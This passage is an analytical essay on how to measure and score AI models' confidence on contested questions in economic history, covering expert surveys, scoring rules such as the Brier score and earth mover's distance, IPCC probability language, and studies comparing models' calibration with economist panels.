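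The week after the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, the Clark Center asked its US and European panels of economists whether institutions such as constitutions, laws and property rights "substantially shape" economic decisions, policies and outcomes. In the poll, *Institutions and Prosperity*, all 43 US panelists who answered agreed, 31 of them strongly, as did all 41 Europeans who voted.

That result is weak evidence for the institutional explanation because the question was so easy to agree with. Nancy Stokey of Chicago, who strongly agreed, called it "a slogan it's hard to disagree with". Edward Glaeser, whose paper had argued that the settler mortality study might have measured education instead, agreed with a confidence of 8, while Acemoglu agreed with a confidence of 7. Someone who thinks geography matters twice as much as institutions could also have agreed. Anil Kashyap commented that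 "the competing idea is geography", but the poll did not ask about geography or culture.

Fewer agreed with a more specific claim, that democracies deliver substantially better long-run growth on average. Of the 43 Americans, 36 agreed, six were uncertain and one had no opinion. Among the Europeans, 30 agreed, ten were uncertain and one disagreed. Voth, one of the uncertain Europeans, gave that answer a confidence of 9, which presumably means that Voth was quite sure the evidence leaves the matter open, not that Voth didn't know the evidence.

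Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, studied 8,425 votes that 49 members of the American panel cast between 2011 and 2018. From these votes they identified the main dimension of disagreement, which ran from favouring free markets to favouring government intervention. It separated every economist with Republican ties from every economist with Democratic ties. They classed economists far from the middle of this dimension as strongly ideological, and questions that divided the panel along it, such as those on the minimum wage, as ideologically charged.

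The panel's confidence was mostly sensible. Members were less confident on questions that divided their colleagues, and about 0.9 points more confident in their own specialism. Strong ideology made no clear difference to confidence overall, but on the most charged fifth of the questions, the most ideological fifth of the economists were 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth. This happened on both sides, so a policymaker who consulted one economist from each could hear two contradictory answers, both very confident.

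Nobody has the right answers to compare the votes with, so the votes can't show that these economists were overconfident. Some may have been confident because they were right. Still, the Clark Center publishes its results weighted by confidence, and on charged questions that weighting would tend to favour the people with the strongest ideological commitments. A model that cites the panel should therefore use the plain count of votes. Weighting could not have changed the unanimous vote on institutions, but it could matter on questions about colonialism or foreign aid, where views of markets and governments affect the answers.

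Economists disagree about how deep this division goes. An earlier analysis of the panel by Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl, quoted in the newspaper Dawn, found "no evidence of different camps" and close to full consensus wherever the research literature was large. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the free-market line explained only about a tenth of the variation in the votes.

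### The question nobody seems to have asked

None of these surveys asks specialists to compare institutions, geography and culture as explanations of why some countries are rich. The American Economic Association's propositions are mostly about policy and the American economy, and all of Whaples's are about American history. Buchner and colleagues asked mainly about one study, and the Clark Center asked about institutions alone. There doesn't seem to be a more recent survey of economic historians that asks for this comparison. So in a model's answer, the claim that most economists regard institutions as the main cause may be right, but it is an inference from what economists write, not a survey result.

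A three-way vote might not be very informative anyway. *How the World Became Rich (Part I)*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, argues that what matters is how the explanations interact, and that institutional changes in Britain and the Dutch Republic make sense only in their cultural context. A specialist who believes this would have no suitable option to choose. A better survey would compare specific places, such as Britain and China in 1800 or Chile and Nigeria today, and ask how much of the gap would have remained if one factor had been different. It would also have to include historians and geographers, and report each group's answers separately.

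### Measures that don't ask for opinions

A survey records what experts conclude, but it can't show how much their conclusions depend on choices made during the analysis. Many-analyst studies examine this by giving several research teams the same data and question, having them work independently, and comparing the results.

In 2022 Nate Breznau and a large group of co-authors published *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, one of the biggest studies of how results vary when different researchers analyse the same data. Seventy-three teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They produced more than 1,200 estimates, of which about 58 per cent showed no clear effect, 25 per cent showed that immigration reduced support, and 17 per cent that it increased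 support. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of this variation. More than 95 per cent of it remained unexplained even after the organisers had recorded every analytical decision they could identify.

One team's margin of error doesn't include this kind of uncertainty, and a survey of experts would also miss it if they had all read the same published paper. The dispute over settler mortality resembles a many-analyst study with two teams, except that each side knew the other's results. A proper version might give thirty teams the archival sources and ask each to construct its own death rates before estimating anything. Even if all thirty agreed, they could be wrong because the sources were bad. The method also works only for questions that a dataset can address, which excludes much of what historians argue about, such as whether the Enlightenment changed how people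 thought about invention.

Another approach is to build databases of the causal claims that scholars have published. Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer used a language model to extract causal claims from more than 44,000 economics working papers and mark which ones rested on a causal method such as instrumental variables. The share using such methods rose from about 4 per cent in 1990 to about 28 per cent in 2020. No questionnaire could cover so many narrow claims, or show how the evidence behind them has changed over several decades.

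But a published claim stays in the database after other scholars have stopped believing it, and ten papers that repeat a claim look like ten pieces of support. The extraction also makes mistakes. The entry for Broadberry's *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* lists five causal claims, including one that the Great Divergence caused China's economy to stagnate. That claim isn't in the paper's abstract, which dates the divergence to the eighteenth century and warns against the crude picture of a stagnating Asia. The entry also gives Chinese stagnation a subject code that economists use for socialist and transitional economies, although the period is a couple of centuries too early for that code. Such a database is useful for finding papers to read, but counting its entries would be a poor way to measure what the field believes.

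### Does a split among experts mean the evidence is balanced?

An even split among experts doesn't show that the evidence is evenly balanced. In the New Deal vote, the economists split evenly and the historians voted almost three to one, though both groups were judging the same events. The evidence can't have been both balanced and lopsided, so at least one of the votes reflected something else as well.

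Part of the explanation may be who takes part in a debate. Scholars who regard a question as closed tend to stop writing about it, so a survey of recent authors on the topic will find more division than exists among everyone competent to judge. Recruiting through citations can also favour one side. Buchner and colleagues found 2,493 authors who had cited the original study and only 58 who had cited Albouy's comment, and many people cite a study because they rely on it. This would have favoured the original authors. If critics were more eager to reply, that would have favoured Albouy, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

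Opinions also change over time, and not always because the evidence has changed. In 2011, 63 per cent of the economists in the American Economic Association's survey agreed, at least with provisos, that a large trade deficit harms the economy. In 2020, 65 per cent disagreed. The share agreeing outright that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell in every round, from 63 per cent in 1990 to 30 per cent in 2020. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the biggest shifts in their survey, but they did not test this. Changes in the membership or in national politics might explain some of the shifts.

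Changes in method have a similar effect. Economists are much more sceptical of instrumental variables now than they were when Albouy's comment appeared, so the participants in 2024 judged a 2001 study by stricter standards than its first readers did. This may be progress, since the stricter standards came from finding real problems. But the vote could have gone differently in 2012, even with the same death rates.

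The opposite error is to treat a majority as proof. Suppose that each expert had judged the settler mortality dispute independently and had a 55 per cent chance of being right. About 177 sided with Albouy and 132 with the original authors, a difference of 45. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of Albouy would be

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)⁴⁵ ≈ 8,000 to 1

A vote of 51 per cent to 38 does not justify that much confidence. The calculation assumes that the experts judged independently, but they had read the same three papers and learned from similar teachers. Their votes therefore provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent judgements would.

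What a split among experts shows depends on why it persists. Buchner and colleagues suggest that this one has lasted because there is no independent way to check the original estimate. Checking it requires knowing which death rates to use, and the experts disagree about that too. The sociologist Harry Collins called this situation the experimenters' regress. Experts who know the papers well, or who have higher professional standing, don't clearly favor one side, so ignorance doesn't explain the split well. An outsider can reasonably treat this question as open. That would be less reasonable for the New Deal, where experts' training predicts a good deal about which side they take. An outsider should look at the arguments in that debate before concluding that they are equally good.

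## What a model's confidence should match, and how to score it

Suppose a model gives a probability of 70 per cent to the claim that institutions account for more than half of the income gap between Chile and Nigeria. Whether this is too high or too low depends on what we compare it with, which could be the truth, the opinions of experts, the degree of belief that the evidence would justify, or results that can be checked later. The model's probability can match one of these without matching the others.

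### Four targets for confidence

Ordinary calibration compares confidence with the truth. This assumes that the claim is definite enough to be true or false, and that someone will eventually find out which. We could make the claim about Chile and Nigeria definite by choosing a scale and defining "account for" as the part of the gap that would close if Nigeria had Chile's institutions and nothing else changed. But nobody can run that experiment, so we can't grade the 70 per cent against the truth.

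Expert opinion has the advantage that researchers can measure it now. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the target for tasks on which specialists disagree, such as deciding whether a skin lesion is malignant. The model's confidence in an answer should equal the probability that a randomly chosen expert would pick that answer. This is the right target for a claim about the field, but using it for a claim about the world assumes that the split among experts reflects the evidence. On the New Deal, a model would answer 49 per cent if it copied the economists Whaples surveyed and 27 per cent if it copied the historians. It would also copy any mistake that the whole panel shared.

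We could instead ask what someone would believe after reading all the evidence and reasoning about it without error or bias. This is probably closest to what people want when they ask a model a question. But we have no such reader to consult, and the evidence may not justify one exact number. In the invented case of the mill owner's letter, two careful historians reached 80 and 31 per cent because they started from different odds.

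Experts can still assess how well a model supports its answer when there is no answer key. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) discuss how to do this for models' readings of literature. They argue that scholars can reject an interpretation and still recognise that it is well supported. They would have experts judge separately whether an answer contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects the evidence to its conclusion, and how plausible the competing interpretations are. An economist who favours geography could then give a good grade to a careful case for institutions, and a bad grade to a model that was 95 per cent sure of institutions because of the settler mortality study alone. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown such grades to be reliable enough for evaluating models.

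The remaining target is a claim's checkable consequences, such as the results of replications and later data. If settler mortality affected incomes through institutions, the relationship should still hold with more accurate death rates and better statistical methods. Checks like these give results within years, but they often don't show whether the claim itself is true. Institutions could still explain most of the income gap between countries even if all of Albouy's corrections are right, and a replication that reuses the same death rates mainly confirms the arithmetic. Mokyr's account of useful knowledge also has fewer checkable consequences than a regression does, so a model graded only on them would be graded mostly on econometrics.

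For causal claims, the best target for a model's confidence seems to be the justified degree of belief. Expert opinion and later results are imperfect evidence of how close the model has come to that target. When a model reports what economists think, the report should match their actual views.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Where the answers are known, scoring is easy. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives to a claim, and let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average squared error:

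Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. If its real belief is *q* and it states *p*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Not every reasonable-looking score works this way. If we averaged the plain gap between *p* and *y*, a model that believed 70 per cent could expect a score of 0.42 for stating it, and a better score of 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

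Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. We group the claims by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the stated probability and the share of claims that were true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all claims) × |share true − average stated probability|

Suppose three models assess the same ten claims about economic history, six of which are true.

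| Model | Stated probabilities | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% for every claim | 0.24 | 0 |
| Informed | 90% for the six true claims, 10% for the four false ones | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Overconfident | 90% for five claims and 60% for the other five, with three true in each group | 0.285 | 0.15 |

For the overconfident model, the claims at 90 per cent add 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 to the total squared error, and those at 60 per cent add 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. Dividing the total of 2.85 by the ten claims gives a Brier score of 0.285. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30 in the first group and matches it in the second. Each group has half the claims, so the calibration error is the average of 0.30 and 0, which is 0.15.

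The flat model, like a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning, has a calibration error of zero, but the informed model has a far better Brier score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) makes the related point that two models with similar average calibration can differ greatly in the confidence they give to individual answers.

Both formulas contain *y*, so they need an answer key, and we have none for Chile and Nigeria. Letting the majority of experts decide what counts as true can reward overconfidence, as Tao and colleagues show with a simulated classification task. In one group of cases, experts would split 70 to 30, but a key based on majority vote marks the more popular answer correct every time. A standard correction fitted to that key cut the calibration error measured against the vote from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the error measured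 against the actual split from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. In the settler mortality dispute, where 51 per cent of the specialists leaned towards Albouy, the same procedure would reward a model for being nearly certain that Albouy was right.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The alternative is to score a model against the whole split. In the survey by Buchner and colleagues, 38 per cent of specialists leaned towards the original authors, 11 per cent were neutral and 51 per cent leaned towards Albouy. Suppose model A predicts 80, 10 and 10 per cent for these shares, and model B predicts 40, 20 and 40. A test based only on the most popular answer would mark A wrong and would have no clear way to score B's tie.

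Earth mover's distance treats each set of shares as a row of piles of earth, and measures how much earth we would have to move, and how far, to turn one row into the other. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), a competition in classifying tweets, gives a formula for ordered categories one step apart. We keep a running total of each set's shares from one end of the scale, then sum the absolute differences between the two totals at each category.

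| Running total | Panel | Model A | Gap for A | Model B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Original authors or neutral | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.83** | | **0.13** |

The last running total is always 1, so we can leave it out. We can check the result by multiplying the number of points we move by the number of steps we move them. To turn A's answer into the panel's, we move 1 point one step, from the original authors to neutral, and 41 points two steps, from the original authors to Albouy, for a total of 1 + 82 = 83. For B, we move 2 points two steps and 9 points one step, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13.

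The largest possible distance with three categories is 2. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares models with the American public, rescales the distance so that 1 is a perfect match. On that scale, A gets about 0.59 and B about 0.94. The same study compares refusals separately. It makes sense to do the same here, because a refusal is not a prediction that every specialist is neutral.

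Very small distances mean little because, with 347 respondents, even a model that gave the true shares among all such specialists would be about 0.04 away on average by chance alone. The low response rate could add much more.

The measure also works only when the answers have an order. If a panel voted for institutions, geography or culture as the main cause, no option would lie between the other two. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) therefore relies mainly on Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the shares option by option and ignores their order, and adds earth mover's distance as a check because many of its questions have ordered answers. On those questions, Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't reflect how far along the scale a prediction is from the experts' answers. If every expert were in the Albouy camp, a model that predicted a fully neutral panel would get the same distance as a model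 that put everyone on the opposite side.

### Two panels with the same average

Suppose 50 experts on a panel are certain that a claim is true and 50 are certain that it is false. On another panel, all 100 experts think the odds are even. The average probability is 50 per cent on both panels, and a model with no other information could reasonably adopt it in either case, but its answer should make clear whether the experts disagree or are all unsure.

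On the divided panel, half of the experts are completely wrong, though we don't know which half. Their individual Brier scores would average 0.5 whichever half is right, because half would score 0 and half would score 1. Members of the undecided panel would each score 0.25, and all of them may have judged the evidence perfectly. A good answer about the divided panel would say that experts disagree and explain what they disagree about, since a reader who understands the dispute may find a reason to side with one camp. For the undecided panel, the answer should say that specialists agree the evidence is inconclusive, and perhaps what evidence would help.

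A survey can distinguish the panels only if it records each expert's own probability. Hershcovich and colleagues recommend this when the answers are mutually exclusive, to keep each expert's uncertainty separate from disagreement between experts. Earth mover's distance then separates the panels easily, because every expert's probability on one panel would have to shift by 50 percentage points to match the other.

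A third panel might answer 50 per cent because its members know nothing about the subject. A single number can't distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual ways of asking models for a probability fail systematically on ambiguous questions, and propose methods based on imprecise probabilities, which can take the form of a range. A model could then answer "45 to 55 per cent" when good evidence is evenly balanced, and "10 to 90 per cent" when the answer depends almost entirely on one's starting assumptions. Ranges are harder to score. A model that always answered "0 to 100 per cent" would never be wrong, so a scoring method has to penalise width as well as error.

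### When the confidence is in words

Most answers about history contain words such as "probably" rather than numbers. The best-known attempt to fix the meaning of such words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined seven terms for likelihood:

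| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's guidance separates likelihood from confidence, which has five levels from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Confidence is not a probability, but it can appear alongside a likelihood. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes a sentence in which the IPCC calls a range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide "likely" and adds "with high confidence". The guidance also tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

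Some of this would suit history well. Where the direction of an effect is known but its size is not, authors should give a level of confidence if they can, and otherwise describe the evidence and the agreement. Research on how institutions affect income roughly fits this case. A model could express high confidence that institutions affect income, and add that the evidence on the size of the effect is limited and agreement is low.

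The IPCC's likelihood terms transfer less well to history. Dethier found that the IPCC's "likely" rests on classical statistics in some places and Bayesian statistics in others, so it has no single meaning even in climate science. When a model writes that coal was "likely" essential to British growth, there is usually no calculation behind the word.

Readers also don't always follow the definitions they are given. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people in 24 countries and found that they took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They did this even though they could see the table of definitions, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Putting the numbers next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than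 90%)", brought their readings closer to the intended ones in all the samples.

Even IPCC authors don't keep the confidence and likelihood scales fully separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, found that IPCC authors gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". This is understandable, since weaker evidence is a reason to be less sure of the range.

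In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave them higher values. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37. A reader who sees "it is possible that culture mattered most" may therefore give the claim a lower probability than the model would. People also disagree with each other about "possible", with some placing it near zero and others near 50 per cent.

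They also gave each model a number, asked for a word that expressed it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

These tests used words in isolation, but context changes what the words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research finding that people read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models give the same word a higher number when it is attached to a statement they believe, an effect much larger in models than in people. So "probably" might mean a different probability in a model's sentence about institutions than in its sentence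 about solar eclipses.

A model's hedges can also be tested by whether they show when it is wrong. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges did this poorly, although careful prompting made their wording competitive with other measures of confidence. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the values that people give to 115 expressions and used them to predict whether models' answers were correct. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. They improved when the researchers learned a new value for each expression from the model's own right and wrong answers. That method needs questions with known answers, and theirs came from mathematics, science and medicine. Nobody knows whether a value learned for "probably"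 on school mathematics would hold in an answer about the Great Divergence.

Readers make the problem worse by trusting models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. According to UC Irvine's summary (2025), people generally tend to overestimate how accurate the answers are. Longer explanations also made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate. Contested questions tend to get long answers, so a model answering one would do well to put a rough numerical range next to any important probability word, such as "likely".

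### Testing confidence without an answer key

We can detect some errors in a model's confidence even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose a model says in one conversation that there is a 70 per cent chance that institutions account for more than half of the gap between Chile and Nigeria, and in another that there is a 50 per cent chance that they account for half or less. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 120. Taking 10 points off each gives 60 and 40. The table shows the sum of the squared errors on the two claims.

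| If the true share is | Error with 70 and 50 | Error with 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Half or less | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected answers score 0.02 better whichever claim is true, so the original answers were worse than they needed to be.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two models. In its example, one model gives 10 per cent to half of the cases and 70 per cent to the rest, while the other always gives 50. Their averages are 40 and 50, so they can't both be calibrated. Kong and colleagues have to assume that one is well calibrated before they can correct the other. For each of three small models, they used the version from before the final stage of training as the reference. Such versions tend to be less accurate but better calibrated. This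 cut the finished versions' calibration error by more than 40 per cent on common multiple-choice tests. In history, it would be hard to justify trusting any model as the reference.

A coherence test also has to use claims that exclude each other. Interacting causes can each account for most of a gap, so a model can give a 70 per cent probability to each of these claims without contradicting itself: "better institutions would have closed most of the gap" and "better geography would have closed most of the gap".

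Rewording the question is another test. A model should give the claim that institutions account for more than half of the gap the same probability whether we ask if it is right or if it is wrong, and whether or not the person asking mentions a fondness for geography. If equivalent wordings produce probabilities between 45 and 75 per cent, a single answer of 70 is less precise than it looks. But the wordings have to be equivalent. Moving the question from incomes today to Britain and China in 1800 changes the outcome to be explained, and a model that still answered 70 per cent might not be responding to the change.

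These two tests can expose bad confidence, but passing them doesn't show that a model's confidence is good, because a model that gave 50 per cent to every claim and its opposite would pass both.

Predicting new research can provide some of that missing evidence. Before a replication, a revised income series or a survey of specialists comes out, we can ask a model to predict the results, then grade its prediction with the ordinary scores. Buchner and colleagues closed their survey in May 2024 and published it in 2026, so a model whose training data ended between those dates could have predicted how the respondents split, and we could have graded the prediction by earth mover's distance.

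The result has to be absent from the training data, which is hard to ensure because economists often circulate papers long before a journal publishes them, as Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson did with the settler mortality study. A journal's publication date is therefore a poor guide to whether the training data included the result. The test also needs many results. If a model gives 70 per cent to each of 20 independent predictions, the share that come true has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the test could hardly distinguish a model that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent. Journals may also prefer surprising findings, in which case a model could score well by learning editors' preferences.

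Good predictions about new studies would still be some reason to trust a model's confidence on claims that nobody can check, provided the studies bear on those claims. If a many-analyst study had thirty teams reconstruct the settler death rates from the archives, models could predict how many teams would find a clear effect of institutions. Accurate predictions would show that a model's confidence reflected how fragile the original estimate was, but not that the model could correctly explain why Nigeria is poorer than Chile.

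## How the confidence of current models compares with expert opinion

The most direct comparison between model and expert confidence comes from economics, where the Clark Center's panels vote on propositions and rate how sure they are. Historians don't seem to have a panel like this. Researchers have tested what models know about history, but mostly with questions that have agreed answers.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

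Gürdal and Torul collected the votes that 179 economists on three panels cast on 885 propositions between November 2011 and January 2026. They put each proposition to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, pick one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give a sentence or two of reasoning, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer.

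A model counted as correct when it chose the modal vote, the experts' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash did so on 64.6 per cent of the propositions, GPT-5.2 on 63.6 per cent, and Grok 4.1, which came last, on 45.2 per cent. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was within one step of the modal vote on 96.6 per cent of propositions. The table shows one leading model from each company.

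| | Average confidence (out of 10) | Matched the modal vote | Voted "uncertain" | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 5.8 | 52% | 21% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7 | 64% | 20% | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 59% | 33% | 0.101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.0 | 61% | 12% | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 7.3 | 52% | 8% | 0.212 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.4 | 45% | 1% | 0.391 |

The models voted more mildly than the experts but gave higher confidence ratings. Experts chose "strongly agree" in 13.1 per cent of their responses, compared with 0.1 per cent for the models, but their average confidence was 5.78 out of 10, compared with 7.47 for the models. Whether the models seem cautious or overconfident therefore depends on whether one looks at their votes or their ratings.

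The method may partly explain the lack of strong votes. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 50 per cent and "strongly agree" 30 per cent. At temperature zero it will answer "agree" every time, whereas about 30 per cent of a panel of economists with the same spread of views would vote "strongly agree". A fairer comparison would set how often the models answer "strongly agree" against how often it was the panel's most common answer.

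Gürdal and Torul calculated calibration errors by treating a confidence of 7 out of 10 as a 70 per cent chance of matching the panel's most common answer. By this measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the experts. This comparison also needs some care, because the panel asks its members how sure they are of their own votes, not how likely their colleagues are to agree. An economist who is right when most of the panel is wrong is scored as incorrect. The experts' 52 per cent is the share of votes that went to the most common answer, whereas a model could in principle score 100 per cent by learning which answer is most popular.

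Gürdal and Torul also found that the most confident experts chose the most common answer less often than moderately confident ones, and they suggest that very confident experts tend to hold minority views. The pattern may instead arise because very confident economists are more likely to choose "strongly agree", which counts as a miss whenever the most common answer is "agree".

### Do models do worse where experts disagree?

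The models matched the experts less often on propositions from after 2019. Gürdal and Torul tested whether the propositions' recency explained this. They measured each model's error as the number of steps between its answer and the experts' most common vote, and found a weak upward trend over the years. When they controlled for how widely the experts' votes were spread and how many experts were uncertain, the trend shrank by about 74 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They concluded that models fail on contested questions rather than recent ones.

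Matching the modal vote is inherently harder when the votes are split. For example, 50 economists might vote on two propositions. On the first, 45 agree and 5 are uncertain. On the second, 20 agree, 16 are uncertain and 14 disagree. A model that answers like a randomly chosen economist will match the modal vote 90 per cent of the time on the first proposition and 40 per cent on the second, although it resembles the experts equally well on both. If three economists had moved from "agree" to "uncertain" on the second proposition, the modal vote would have become "uncertain", and a model that answered "agree" would have been marked wrong instead of right.

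The experts also agreed with each other less on contested propositions. Two panel members gave the same answer 46.5 per cent of the time on the most settled third of the propositions, but only 31.2 per cent of the time on the most contested third. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish agreeing with the dominant view from being correct. They could have compared each model with an expert whose own vote was left out of the count, to show that models do worse than the split among experts alone would predict. Without that comparison, we know that models depart further from the most common answer on contested questions, but not that they understand those questions less well. The same objection applies to their finding that calibration is much worse on contested questions, since it uses the same definition of a correct answer.

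Several of their other results don't depend on the modal vote. The most useful is how far each model lowers its confidence when experts disagree. The standard deviation of the votes is 0 when a panel unanimously agrees and 1 when half agree and half disagree. They estimate that this increase would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence by about 2.5 points out of 10, and Grok 4.1's by only 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also voted "uncertain" more often when experts were more divided, while Grok 4.1 almost never did. The main accuracy score gives no credit for this, because it counts "uncertain" as wrong whenever more experts chose "agree".

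Two models also gave the same answer 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for two economists. This is partly because the models rarely used the "strongly" options, but their votes were also more closely correlated (0.65, compared with 0.37 for the economists). On the most contested third of the propositions, models still agreed 61 per cent of the time. Someone who gets the same answer from three chatbots about why some countries are rich should therefore not treat it as three independent opinions.

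Small differences in stated confidence don't mean much. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts and gave a confidence of exactly 0.80 for about 30 per cent of their scores. More than four-fifths of the confidence values fell between 0.70 and 0.95. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt moved 4 to 9 per cent of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt, so the large gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 is more trustworthy than the small gaps.

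Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in the study with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and there don't seem to be comparable results for these. We can't safely extrapolate from the older models either, because calibration error changed unevenly between versions. OpenAI's rose from 0.128 for GPT-4o to 0.208 for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.061 for GPT-5.2, while xAI's roughly doubled between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

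### Predicting what economic studies found

Another way to test models is to use published findings as the answer key. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compiles 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a setting, a cause, an outcome and a result, which can be a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect or a mixed effect. The model is given the first three and has to predict the result.

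This answer key doesn't depend on a vote among economists, so their disagreement alone doesn't make a question harder. But it treats each study's preferred estimate as correct. The settler mortality study would count as showing that institutions have a positive effect on income, even for a reader who found Albouy's criticisms decisive.

The best of 19 models predicted about 84 per cent of the results correctly. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy was 78 per cent for positive effects and 64 per cent for negative ones, but only 35 per cent for mixed results and 19 per cent where the study found no significant effect. Studies that report no effect are rare in the dataset, so even a model that judged every probability perfectly would seldom answer "no effect" if it always named the most likely result. The low accuracy on these studies may therefore not mean that models are too ready to predict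 effects.

A supplementary test of GPT-4o has a similar problem. The model's calibration error reached 0.839 on finance studies that found no effect, but this figure covers only studies with the same result. Even a well-calibrated forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain would look bad if judged only on the days when it rained. A better sign of overconfidence is that when the description of the setting was removed and GPT-4o could answer "unknown", it did so for only 6.8 per cent of the economics questions and 9.4 per cent of the finance ones.

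Lee and colleagues also tested whether models apply a finding too widely. They showed each model the result of one study and asked it to predict the result of a comparable study in a different setting. The two studies had different results in 124 of the 415 pairs. On these pairs, the models were right 55.8 per cent of the time without the first study's result and 44.3 per cent with it. An answer to the standing prompt could make the same mistake by using a result about former colonies to explain why Britain industrialised before China. Some newer models did much better on the pairs with different results, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6 per cent and GPT-4o 33.9 per cent.

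Three economists tried ten questions from each task, and their scores were not clearly better than the models'. When predicting from another study, they got 70.0 per cent right overall, compared with an average of 68.9 per cent for the proprietary models on the same questions. They did better than the models where the two studies differed (47.2 per cent against 36.3), but worse when the researchers had deliberately given a false result for the first study (23.3 against 50.3). Each task had 30 responses, so one answer changes the score by more than 3 points, and the questions often fell outside the economists' specialisms. We therefore can't tell whether economists or models are better at the task, but a competent economist can clearly score low on it.

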